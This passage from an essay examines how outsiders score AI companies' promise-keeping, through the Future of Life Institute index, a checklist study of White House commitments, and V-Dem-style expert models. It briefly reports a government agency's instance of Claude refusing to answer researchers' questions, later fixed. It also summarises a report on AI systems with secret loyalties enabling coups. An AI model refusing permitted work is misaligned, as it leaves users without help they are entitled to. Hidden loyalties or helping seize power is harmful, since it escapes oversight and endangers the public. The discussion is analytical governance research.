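The institute's Summer 2026 index measures some of this. Its governance and accountability domain has four indicators, one on company structure and three on whistleblowing: how openly the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B for the domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

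The treatment of actual whistleblowers needs its own indicator, as Meta's case shows. The institute found Meta's written policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's written recommendations also give more information than the grades about who could correct a company. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

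Military use is a new indicator, one of nine in the domain for current harms, which also includes watermarking and user privacy. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole and choose their own weights, so the index gives no company a grade for military use alone. Anthropic's B- for current harms was the highest of any company, although the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike does not affect Anthropic's record of keeping its promises, but it is still unclear whether anyone misused power.

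### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the dispute, most of them uncontested. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Defense One (2026) reported that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 then made similar wording standard in its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

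Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

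On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

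#### As a company keeping its limits

Someone scoring promise-keeping could record that Anthropic kept two limits under severe pressure. This entry would be more informative than most because the company lost business by keeping them. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

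The entry should be narrow, however. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, but it cannot see the military's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means, so it cannot show that nobody used Claude for mass surveillance. The record should also include the restrictions it gave up in the negotiations.

#### As a company defying an elected government

Trump held that the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints should decide how the military fights. On this view, a company that uses its contract to rule out lawful operations is exercising power that no voter gave it. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits only if the military called the company in real time for approval. Requiring such approval during a battle would give a private company real power over soldiers' lives.

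Against this reading, Anthropic had little power over the Pentagon. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to one of them. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Declining to sell a product on the buyer's terms is not misuse of power if the buyer can go elsewhere. The case would be different if no other company could supply a comparable model, or if every company that could supply one also refused. Switching still involved some difficulty, since Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, with Claude in extensive use for critical work.

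#### As a government misusing its power

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. One of the two laws, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and it does not authorise banning contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic's services essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. If she is right, the government used its power for a purpose the law did not authorise, although a court was still able to correct this.

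The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which heard the other challenge, upheld the designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive, and that it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority relied partly on an incident at one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Judge Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon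 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and not only by an adversary. It adds that the judge's permanent injunction against the other designation remains in force. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Someone scoring whether promises were kept can usually ignore motives, but here the same exclusion could be a legitimate purchasing decision or an act of retaliation, depending on why the government did it.

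An act may also be a misuse of power even if a court finds it lawful. According to Steptoe, the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. That deference is common in national security cases, but it makes the ruling weaker evidence that the government used its power properly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.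 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The record should have separate entries, because a single label for the whole affair would hide most of these differences. One entry covers Anthropic's limits (kept, with the caveats above), and another covers misuse of power by Anthropic (not shown, because the Pentagon had alternatives). For the government, the designation under the 2010 law and the ban on contractors' other business count as misuse, based on Judge Lin's findings. The designation under the 2018 law remains disputed at least until the full court acts.

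### Restraint without opportunity

Anthropic has never sabotaged a model that the military was using, but it has no means of doing so, so this is almost no evidence about whether it would. In general, a clean record is weaker evidence of restraint when the actor has had fewer opportunities to misuse its power. Suppose a restrained actor would misuse its power in 2% of its opportunities and an abusive one in 30%. After five opportunities, the chance of a clean record is about 90% for the restrained actor (0.98⁵) and 17% for the abusive one (0.7⁵), or about five times as high for the restrained actor. With no opportunities, both are certain to have a clean record, so an observer can't use it to distinguish them.

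Scorers should therefore count opportunities to misuse power as well as actual abuses, just as they count tested commitments. Five opportunities without an abuse are still weak evidence of restraint if they were all minor, just as a record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of reliability.

The largest gain from misusing advanced AI might be seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group having exclusive access to capabilities such as planning,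 hacking or weapons design. No AI company or government has yet had the full opportunity to seize power this way, so none has a record of declining it.

Outsiders can still observe some safeguards beforehand. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' published specifications and their terms for government customers. They also call for audits to look for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want legislatures to have the capacity to oversee AI projects. An outsider can read a specification, and can often find out how many suppliers an army has or whether a legislative committee employs anyone who understands the models. The Future of Life Institute already scores whether companies publish their models' specifications,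 though none of its 37 indicators is specifically about secret loyalties.

A published rule is still only a commitment, and an audit can miss a well-hidden loyalty. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a developer that trains its model to refuse to help with a coup may also risk losing the government as a customer. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, and that this could justify excluding it. A model that refuses to help with a coup would also constrain its users.

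## Checklists scored from what companies publish

The easiest way to check from outside whether a company has kept its commitments is to look for evidence in what it has published. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments this way. They give a reason for every score, so anyone can recalculate the results, and some of them change when recalculated.

### From eight commitments to 480 scores

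The White House text rarely specifies how much a company has to do. One sentence commits the signatories to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". Wang and colleagues turned this into four yes-or-no questions, one for each item. They divided the other seven commitments in a similar way, for a total of 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment. Each indicator is worth one point or zero, so rating sixteen companies produces 480 scores.

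Each indicator also needs a criterion, because a question such as "does the company protect children?" has no obvious answer. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that it had the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. The researchers refined their criteria during scoring when they disagreed about a case. This made the criteria more exact, but it also means they knew some of the companies' answers when they decided what would count.

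Wang and colleagues used documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They searched for these by hand, then used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They left out leaks, press coverage and outside research, arguing that it is fairer if companies control their own scores through what they choose to publish. Two of them scored every cell independently, agreed on about three-quarters of the cells, and settled the rest in discussion with their two co-authors.

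Where a question concerned a particular model, the study scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1, without establishing that it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply. Microsoft, for example, signed the July 2023 text, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available. Its flagship in the study is Phi-4, a small model. If Phi-4 fell below the threshold, the commitments to test and report on models did not apply to it, and neither a one nor a zero is the right score for them.

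Some of the scoring decisions could easily have gone the other way. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Cohere got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event. Google got a point for reporting its model's limitations in a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI got a zero even though its report on o1 described several safety challenges, because the researchers wanted a comprehensive description of the model's limitations.

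### The results

OpenAI has the highest score, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80.0%), Google with 23 (76.7%) and Microsoft with 22 (73.3%). Apple is last with 4 points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. The mean score is 53.3%. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

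Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two comparisons overlap heavily because all six forum members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

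Part of the forum members' lead comes from the scoring. Their membership earned them the point on two indicators, one about sharing information with other companies and one about belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Removing both indicators for all companies reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has some other cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. The forum's members may also have more people to write documents.

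Commitments that happened to have more indicators count for more in the totals. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewarding outsiders who find flaws has two. If each commitment counts equally, the mean falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

### Two averages for weight security

Wang and colleagues report that companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, but they give two averages for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Both numbers also appear in their published conference paper.

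According to the results section, eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks. If that is correct, the other five companies earned at most two of the three points each, for a total of at most 10 of the 48 available, or 20.8%. The 22.9% figure would then be wrong.

The difference comes from Palantir's score. In the individual cells, Palantir received all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the eleven companies with zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have 8 points between them. Adding Palantir's 3 gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and counting Palantir as zero gives 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. If the commitment did not apply to Palantir, it would be better to leave the company out, which gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

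The same three points affect Palantir's total, which is 14 out of 30 in the cells but 11 out of 30 in the text, a difference of ten percentage points. Scale AI has a smaller discrepancy, as it gets a point for sharing information with other companies in the charts but not in the detailed table. As a result, the company scores average 52.5% in the text and 53.3% in the charts. The abstracts also differ, with a mean of 53% in the version with the full appendices, 54% in the conference paper and 52% in the abstract by Wang and colleagues on the conference's website. These differences hardly change the overall results, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between two companies.

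### Credit for promises that did not apply

One White House commitment is to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced either, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points. Amazon also got a default point because its model produced no audio. Including Palantir's three points for weight security, companies received 36 of the 256 points in the charts for promises that did not apply to them.

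The researchers acknowledge that this is one reason marking AI content has the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%. Among the eight companies that do make audio or images, the average is 83.9%, which is still the highest.

The default points went to untested commitments, which should count neither for nor against a company, so the table below leaves out those points and the corresponding questions.

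| Company | Published score | Default points | Score on the questions that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24/30 = 80.0% | 4 | 20/26 = 76.9% |
| Google | 23/30 = 76.7% | 0 | 23/30 = 76.7% |
| Cohere | 13/30 = 43.3% | 4 | 9/26 = 34.6% |
| Adobe | 11/30 = 36.7% | 0 | 11/30 = 36.7% |
| Inflection | 11/30 = 36.7% | 4 | 7/26 = 26.9% |
| Palantir | 14/30 = 46.7% in the cells, 11/30 = 36.7% in the text | 7 in the cells, 4 in the text | 7/23 = 30.4% |

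Palantir's score depends on how many default points one removes. Its score in the text is 11 out of 30. Removing only the four points for marking content lowers that to 7 out of 26, or 26.9%. The table also leaves out the three questions on weight security, because the researchers excused Palantir from those.

The correction almost eliminates Anthropic's lead over Google near the top of the ranking. It matters more lower down, where Cohere drops from above Adobe to below it. Adobe and Inflection have the same published score, but Adobe earned its four points by building tools that attach a record of origin to images, sound and video, while Inflection got its four because its models generate neither audio nor images.

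This correction also has a drawback, because only companies that make audio or images can earn four fairly easy points. Ignoring those four questions for everyone instead would give Adobe 7 out of 26, the same as Inflection, and no credit for the commitment on which it did best. Anyone comparing two companies will learn more from their scores on each commitment than from the totals.

### What a zero means

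The central objection to the study, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a zero means they found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The difference could be especially large for weight security.

Suppose that 9 out of 15 companies guard their model weights as promised, but only 3 of them describe how they do it. Only those 3 would get credit on a checklist, so the average score would be 20%. The average would also be 20% if only 3 companies guarded their weights and all 3 described how. The true rate of promise-keeping would be 60% in the first case and 20% in the second.

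A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when a company that kept the promise would have reason to publish proof. A company that explains in detail how it catches disloyal employees may help them avoid detection, so silence about this is weak evidence of a breach. But a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws is of little use if they don't know about it. Most of the eight companies that scored zero for such programmes therefore probably did not keep the promise. Cohere may be an exception, since it ran an invitation-only programme but disclosed too little about it to get the point.

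Public reporting is the only commitment that is itself a promise to publish. Companies averaged 64% on it, and only five of the sixteen got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the others missed that point because the criterion was stricter than the promise. In the White House text, companies promised to report the safety evaluations they had carried out, but to include those on dangerous capabilities only where publishing them would be responsible. Wang and colleagues required evaluations of severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results, but none on those weapons, and did not get the point.

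Wang and colleagues defend their use of public evidence by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies say they support transparency. They think most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. For each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure is evidently possible. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report on what they have done, for instance by publishing an account of their actions on each promise six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside what it has done to meet them. Wang and colleagues consider the page a good model, although it is the company's own account.

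This is a good reason to demand disclosure, and perhaps to think less of companies that refuse, but it can't show what a company did when it published nothing. OpenAI's 83.3% is best read as the share of questions for which it had published satisfactory evidence. Apple's 13.3% does not mean that it broke 87% of its promises.

### What a point means

A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even when a company's other conduct went the opposite way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that combat child sexual abuse. The researchers note that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. People who value private messaging may not hold the encryption against Meta, but under the scoring rules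 Meta could not have lost the point for it anyway.

Relying only on company documents has a similar effect. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This could not lower OpenAI's score because the study excluded press coverage and scored a different model, o1.

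People can also disagree about whether a company has done what it promised. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for extending its reward programme to problems with its models, citing a 2023 document. According to Transformer, whose main source was the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, the programme still excluded such problems in 2024. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the programme, but a reader who sees only the score would not know there was any doubt.

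Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. He said the wording on reward programmes was so vague that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their programmes. A stricter scorer could have withheld that point, and more lenient scoring could have raised the overall mean well above 53%.

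### Checklists for other promises and for transparency

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed a promise with a clearer date. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies pledged to help prevent deceptive AI content from interfering with that year's elections. They agreed to work together on detecting such content, run educational campaigns and be transparent (Munich Security Conference, 2024). The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The review came a year after the pledge, when the elections were over, so the reviewers could be sure the promise had come due.

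However, the review relied on the companies' own accounts. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix to the review, describes the method. The reviewers rated the substance and completeness of the companies' claims, assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside information.

The reviewers wrote to the signatories in December 2024 to ask what each had done about every numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described the company's security, testing and watermarks in some detail but did not mention elections. Google referred the reviewers to a progress update it had already published. Asking companies directly lets them supply evidence that a search would miss, which should reduce undeserved zeros. But a company can score well with a full and persuasive letter even if the letter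 is untrue.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, drawing largely on their published safety frameworks. The ratings mainly reflect the quality of a company's plan, so they are closer to measuring the breadth of its commitments than how well it keeps them. A company could ignore an excellent plan and keep its high rating until someone found out.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness itself. Wang and colleagues, who modelled their method on its 2023 edition, describe it as an annual index with 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power that go into a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society. A zero is easier to interpret here, because a company that discloses nothing about its training data is not being open about it. But the company has broken a promise only if it had committed to disclosing that information.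 To measure promise-keeping with the index, a scorer would have to count only the items each company had promised to publish, such as the limitations and safety evaluations in the White House commitment on public reporting.

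## Expert panels and expert surveys

Meta earned a point on Wang and colleagues' checklist for its partnerships with child-protection groups, regardless of its other conduct. In 2026 a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding, and Meta got a D- for current harms.

Experts can weigh a partnership against a jury finding, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. They can also put facts in context, and may know things that companies never published. But outsiders find it much harder to check an expert's judgement, because nobody can recalculate an overall impression. With the White House checklist, by contrast, anyone can redo the calculation and discover that Palantir has two different scores.

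### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the institute chose nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely write about publicly, such as whistleblowing and their relationships with outside testers.

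Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the questionnaire |
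|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C (C+ in the institute's text) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire are also the five highest ranked. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers more to credit.

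Answering the questionnaire can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fits with its own use of a model. It disclosed that the testing finished only after broad internal use, and the institute told it to evaluate the risks earlier. OpenAI also said that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A company that ignored the questionnaire avoided such admissions. xAI, which had answered in every previous edition, did not answer this time.

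The Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments, so a checklist of such commitments would give them low scores. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation as context. It explains, for example, that a national standard on generative AI security is formally only a recommendation, but that regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met its legal duties. A Chinese company that follows the standard may be doing as much as an American company that signs a pledge. The institute left reviewers to judge whether a company's own pledge influences it more than a law or standard that is still in draft.

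#### What outsiders cannot check

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank, but it hides how much they disagreed. Three Cs, for example, produce the same average as an A, a C and an F.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to settle doubts about a reviewer. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 and that later disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. This doesn't show that she graded OpenAI harshly, or that she graded it at all, since not every reviewer graded every domain. But readers who worry about a conflict can't recalculate OpenAI's score with any grades she gave excluded.

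The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at the three. All three companies received an F. A reviewer who thinks a company should get some credit for a clean record would grade these companies higher than one who demands proof of good practice, even if both reviewers agree on the facts.

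The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It often can't tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not disclosing what it does. It left out the protection of model weights because companies publish so little about it, and it says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe.

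### How much of the index concerns commitments

Most of the index measures how safely companies behave, whatever they promised. The institute says so for two domains: the grades for risk assessment are about tests that companies have carried out, and those for current harms are about outcomes. A rough sorting of all 37 indicators gives these totals:

| What the indicators cover | Number | Indicators |
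|---|---|---|
| Whether a commitment exists, or how good its text is | 5 | Four on safety frameworks; signing the EU's code of practice |
| A commitment together with what the company did | 2 | The Seoul commitments; reporting of serious incidents |
| Voluntary acts and endorsements | 3 | Reporting to the G7; answering the institute's questionnaire; endorsing a ban on superintelligence |
| Safety practice and its results | 27 | Testing for dangerous capabilities; watermarking; whistleblower protection |

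The Seoul indicator comes closest to measuring whether companies keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework. Seven of the nine companies in the index have signed, all except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Z.ai and Mistral had not done so two years after the summit.

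This evidence has very little effect on the overall score. The Seoul indicator is one of ten in its domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, it would make up one-sixtieth of the total, and going from an A+ (4.3) to an F on it would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. Reviewers can choose other weights, but nobody outside the panel knows which ones they chose.

Companies may have benefited from signing commitments they did not keep. The institute reports that, in the safety frameworks domain, companies without a framework received only a small increase in their score for signing relevant commitments. If those include the Seoul commitments, Z.ai and Mistral could have received credit for promising to publish a framework while losing marks in the same domain for not having one.

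Elsewhere, the reviewers considered broken and abandoned promises, and several criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. But readers can't tell how much that criticism affected the grades. The institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

### Objections from Mistral and about the institute

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open developers and, according to NDTV, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit the company's approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and received no answer to its questionnaire.

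The ranking gives some support to Mistral's complaint. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, so open developers hold four of the last five places. One indicator covers protection against customers removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder to provide once they have their own copy. But Mistral also got an F for governance, whose four indicators cover company structure and whistleblowing, and an open developer can protect its employees as well as any other company.

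The reviewers graded whole domains, so a critic cannot drop the indicators that disadvantage open developers and see whether Mistral ranks higher, as they could with a checklist.

A second objection is that the institute isn't neutral. It describes its goal as reducing large-scale risks and steering technology to benefit humanity, and it chose the companies, indicators and reviewers. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive is the only one among the nine companies to have signed it, although some employees of the others have. A company that opposes the ban may therefore lose credit without having broken any promise.

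Some reviewers have strong public views too. On the Future of Life Institute's website, David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People who have studied a danger for years are often worried about it, so choosing only reviewers with no opinion would exclude most experts. Including some less worried experts and publishing each reviewer's grades without names would be more useful.

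The institute's views probably do not explain which companies ranked highest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also the top three on Wang and colleagues' checklist, which used different indicators and no panel. But both measures rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on both, which weakens this evidence.

### Correcting for strict and lenient experts

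If one reviewer is stricter than another, averaging their grades doesn't correct for the difference, especially when they grade different companies. V-Dem, which rates states, uses a more elaborate method to address this problem. The same method could also work for scoring whether governments keep their promises, which V-Dem does not do.

V-Dem has recruited more than 4,200 experts, most of whom rate only one country. Typically, five experts independently answer each question for each country and year. One question asks how free people are from political killings, on a scale from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (such killings do not happen). The middle answers are harder to apply because an expert must decide whether the authorities respect this freedom "somewhat" or "mostly". Two experts who agree on the facts may therefore choose different answers.

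Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project deals with this. They assume that each country has a true level, *z*, which nobody can observe directly. Expert *r* perceives that level with some random error:

perceived level = *z* + error

The typical size of the expert's errors is σᵣ. Each expert also has personal cut-off points, or *thresholds*, between one answer and the next. The threshold at the top of answer *k* is τᵣ(*k*), so the expert gives answer *k* when the perceived level is above τᵣ(*k*−1) but no higher than τᵣ(*k*). The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The probability of each answer is then:

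Pr(expert *r* gives answer *k*) = F((τᵣ(*k*) − *z*) / σᵣ) − F((τᵣ(*k*−1) − *z*) / σᵣ)

Here F(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*. The formula is called an ordinal item-response model. Such models come from educational testing, where *z* is a pupil's ability and the answers are right or wrong.

#### An example with two experts

Suppose Ana and Ben are asked how often a government obeys court rulings it dislikes, and can answer "rarely", "sometimes" or "usually". Ana is stricter than Ben. She says "sometimes" when she perceives a level of compliance between 0 and 1.5, and "usually" only above 1.5. Ben says "sometimes" between −1 and 0.5, and "usually" above 0.5. Ana is also more precise, with a typical error of 0.5 compared with Ben's 1.

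Ana answers "sometimes" and Ben answers "usually". The table shows how likely each answer is at several true levels of reliability. If their errors are independent, the probability of getting both answers at a given level is the product of the two probabilities for that level.

| True level *z* | Ana says "sometimes" | Ben says "usually" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
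| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

The two answers best fit a true level of about 1. At that level, the right word is "sometimes" by Ana's standards and "usually" by Ben's, so they may not disagree about the government. If Ana alone had rated one country and Ben alone had rated another, simply comparing their answers would have made Ben's country look better even if the two countries were identical.

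The larger an expert's typical error, the less each answer counts. With a typical error of 1, Ben is 2.2 times as likely to say "usually" when the true level is 1 as when it is 0. If his typical error were 3, he would be only 1.3 times as likely, and his answer would hardly affect the estimate.

The example takes Ana's and Ben's thresholds as known. V-Dem has to estimate every expert's thresholds and errors along with the level of every country, so it needs assumptions. It assumes that no expert reads the scale in reverse, and that experts on the same country have similar thresholds. It also starts each country's estimate near the average of its experts' raw answers. Pemstein and colleagues found that if they started every country at the world average instead, the estimates for some northern European countries with perfect ratings moved towards the middle, because few of their experts had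 rated any other country.

V-Dem also tries not to treat repeated answers as independent evidence. Experts often rate a long stable period all at once, so fifty identical yearly answers may reflect a single judgement. The project therefore counts any period in which none of a country's experts changes an answer as one observation. Counting each year separately would make the experts appear far more reliable than they are.

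V-Dem gives each country an estimate with a range of uncertainty. Its *Methodology* page says that when the ranges for two estimates don't overlap, the project is confident that measurement error does not explain the difference. The Future of Life Institute publishes its averages without such ranges, so readers can't apply the same test to the scores of companies such as Meta and Z.ai.

### Invented cases that everyone rates

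The model can compare Ana with Ben only if they have rated some of the same things. Experts on the same country usually have, but an expert on Norway and an expert on Peru may not have. So V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, or several other countries for a single year. Many refuse to rate countries they don't know well.

Its other solution is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an imaginary country that every expert can rate without special knowledge. V-Dem has used vignettes in every survey round since 2016. The researchers write each one to fall near the boundary between two answers, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to differ. Response rates among returning experts have often approached 80 percent. Some vignettes work badly because experts can't agree even on their order from worst to best, and in 2018 V-Dem replaced about a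 fifth of the vignettes, those that had performed least well.

The same technique would work for promises by AI companies. Experts could rate an invented developer that promised to publish the results of three safety tests before releasing a model, but published two on time and the third a week late. If one expert says the developer "mostly" kept its promise and another says "partly", that suggests they have different standards, because both have the same facts. Researchers could then adjust the experts' ratings of real companies to account for the difference.

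The Future of Life Institute could easily add a few such cases to its grading sheets. Without them, it would have trouble using V-Dem's full model. The institute's scale has 13 letter grades, from A+ to F, so the model would have to estimate 12 thresholds for each reviewer, who gives only nine grades in any domain. With so few grades, it is hard to tell a strict reviewer from one who happened to grade weak companies.

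### Do gloomy experts lower the scores?

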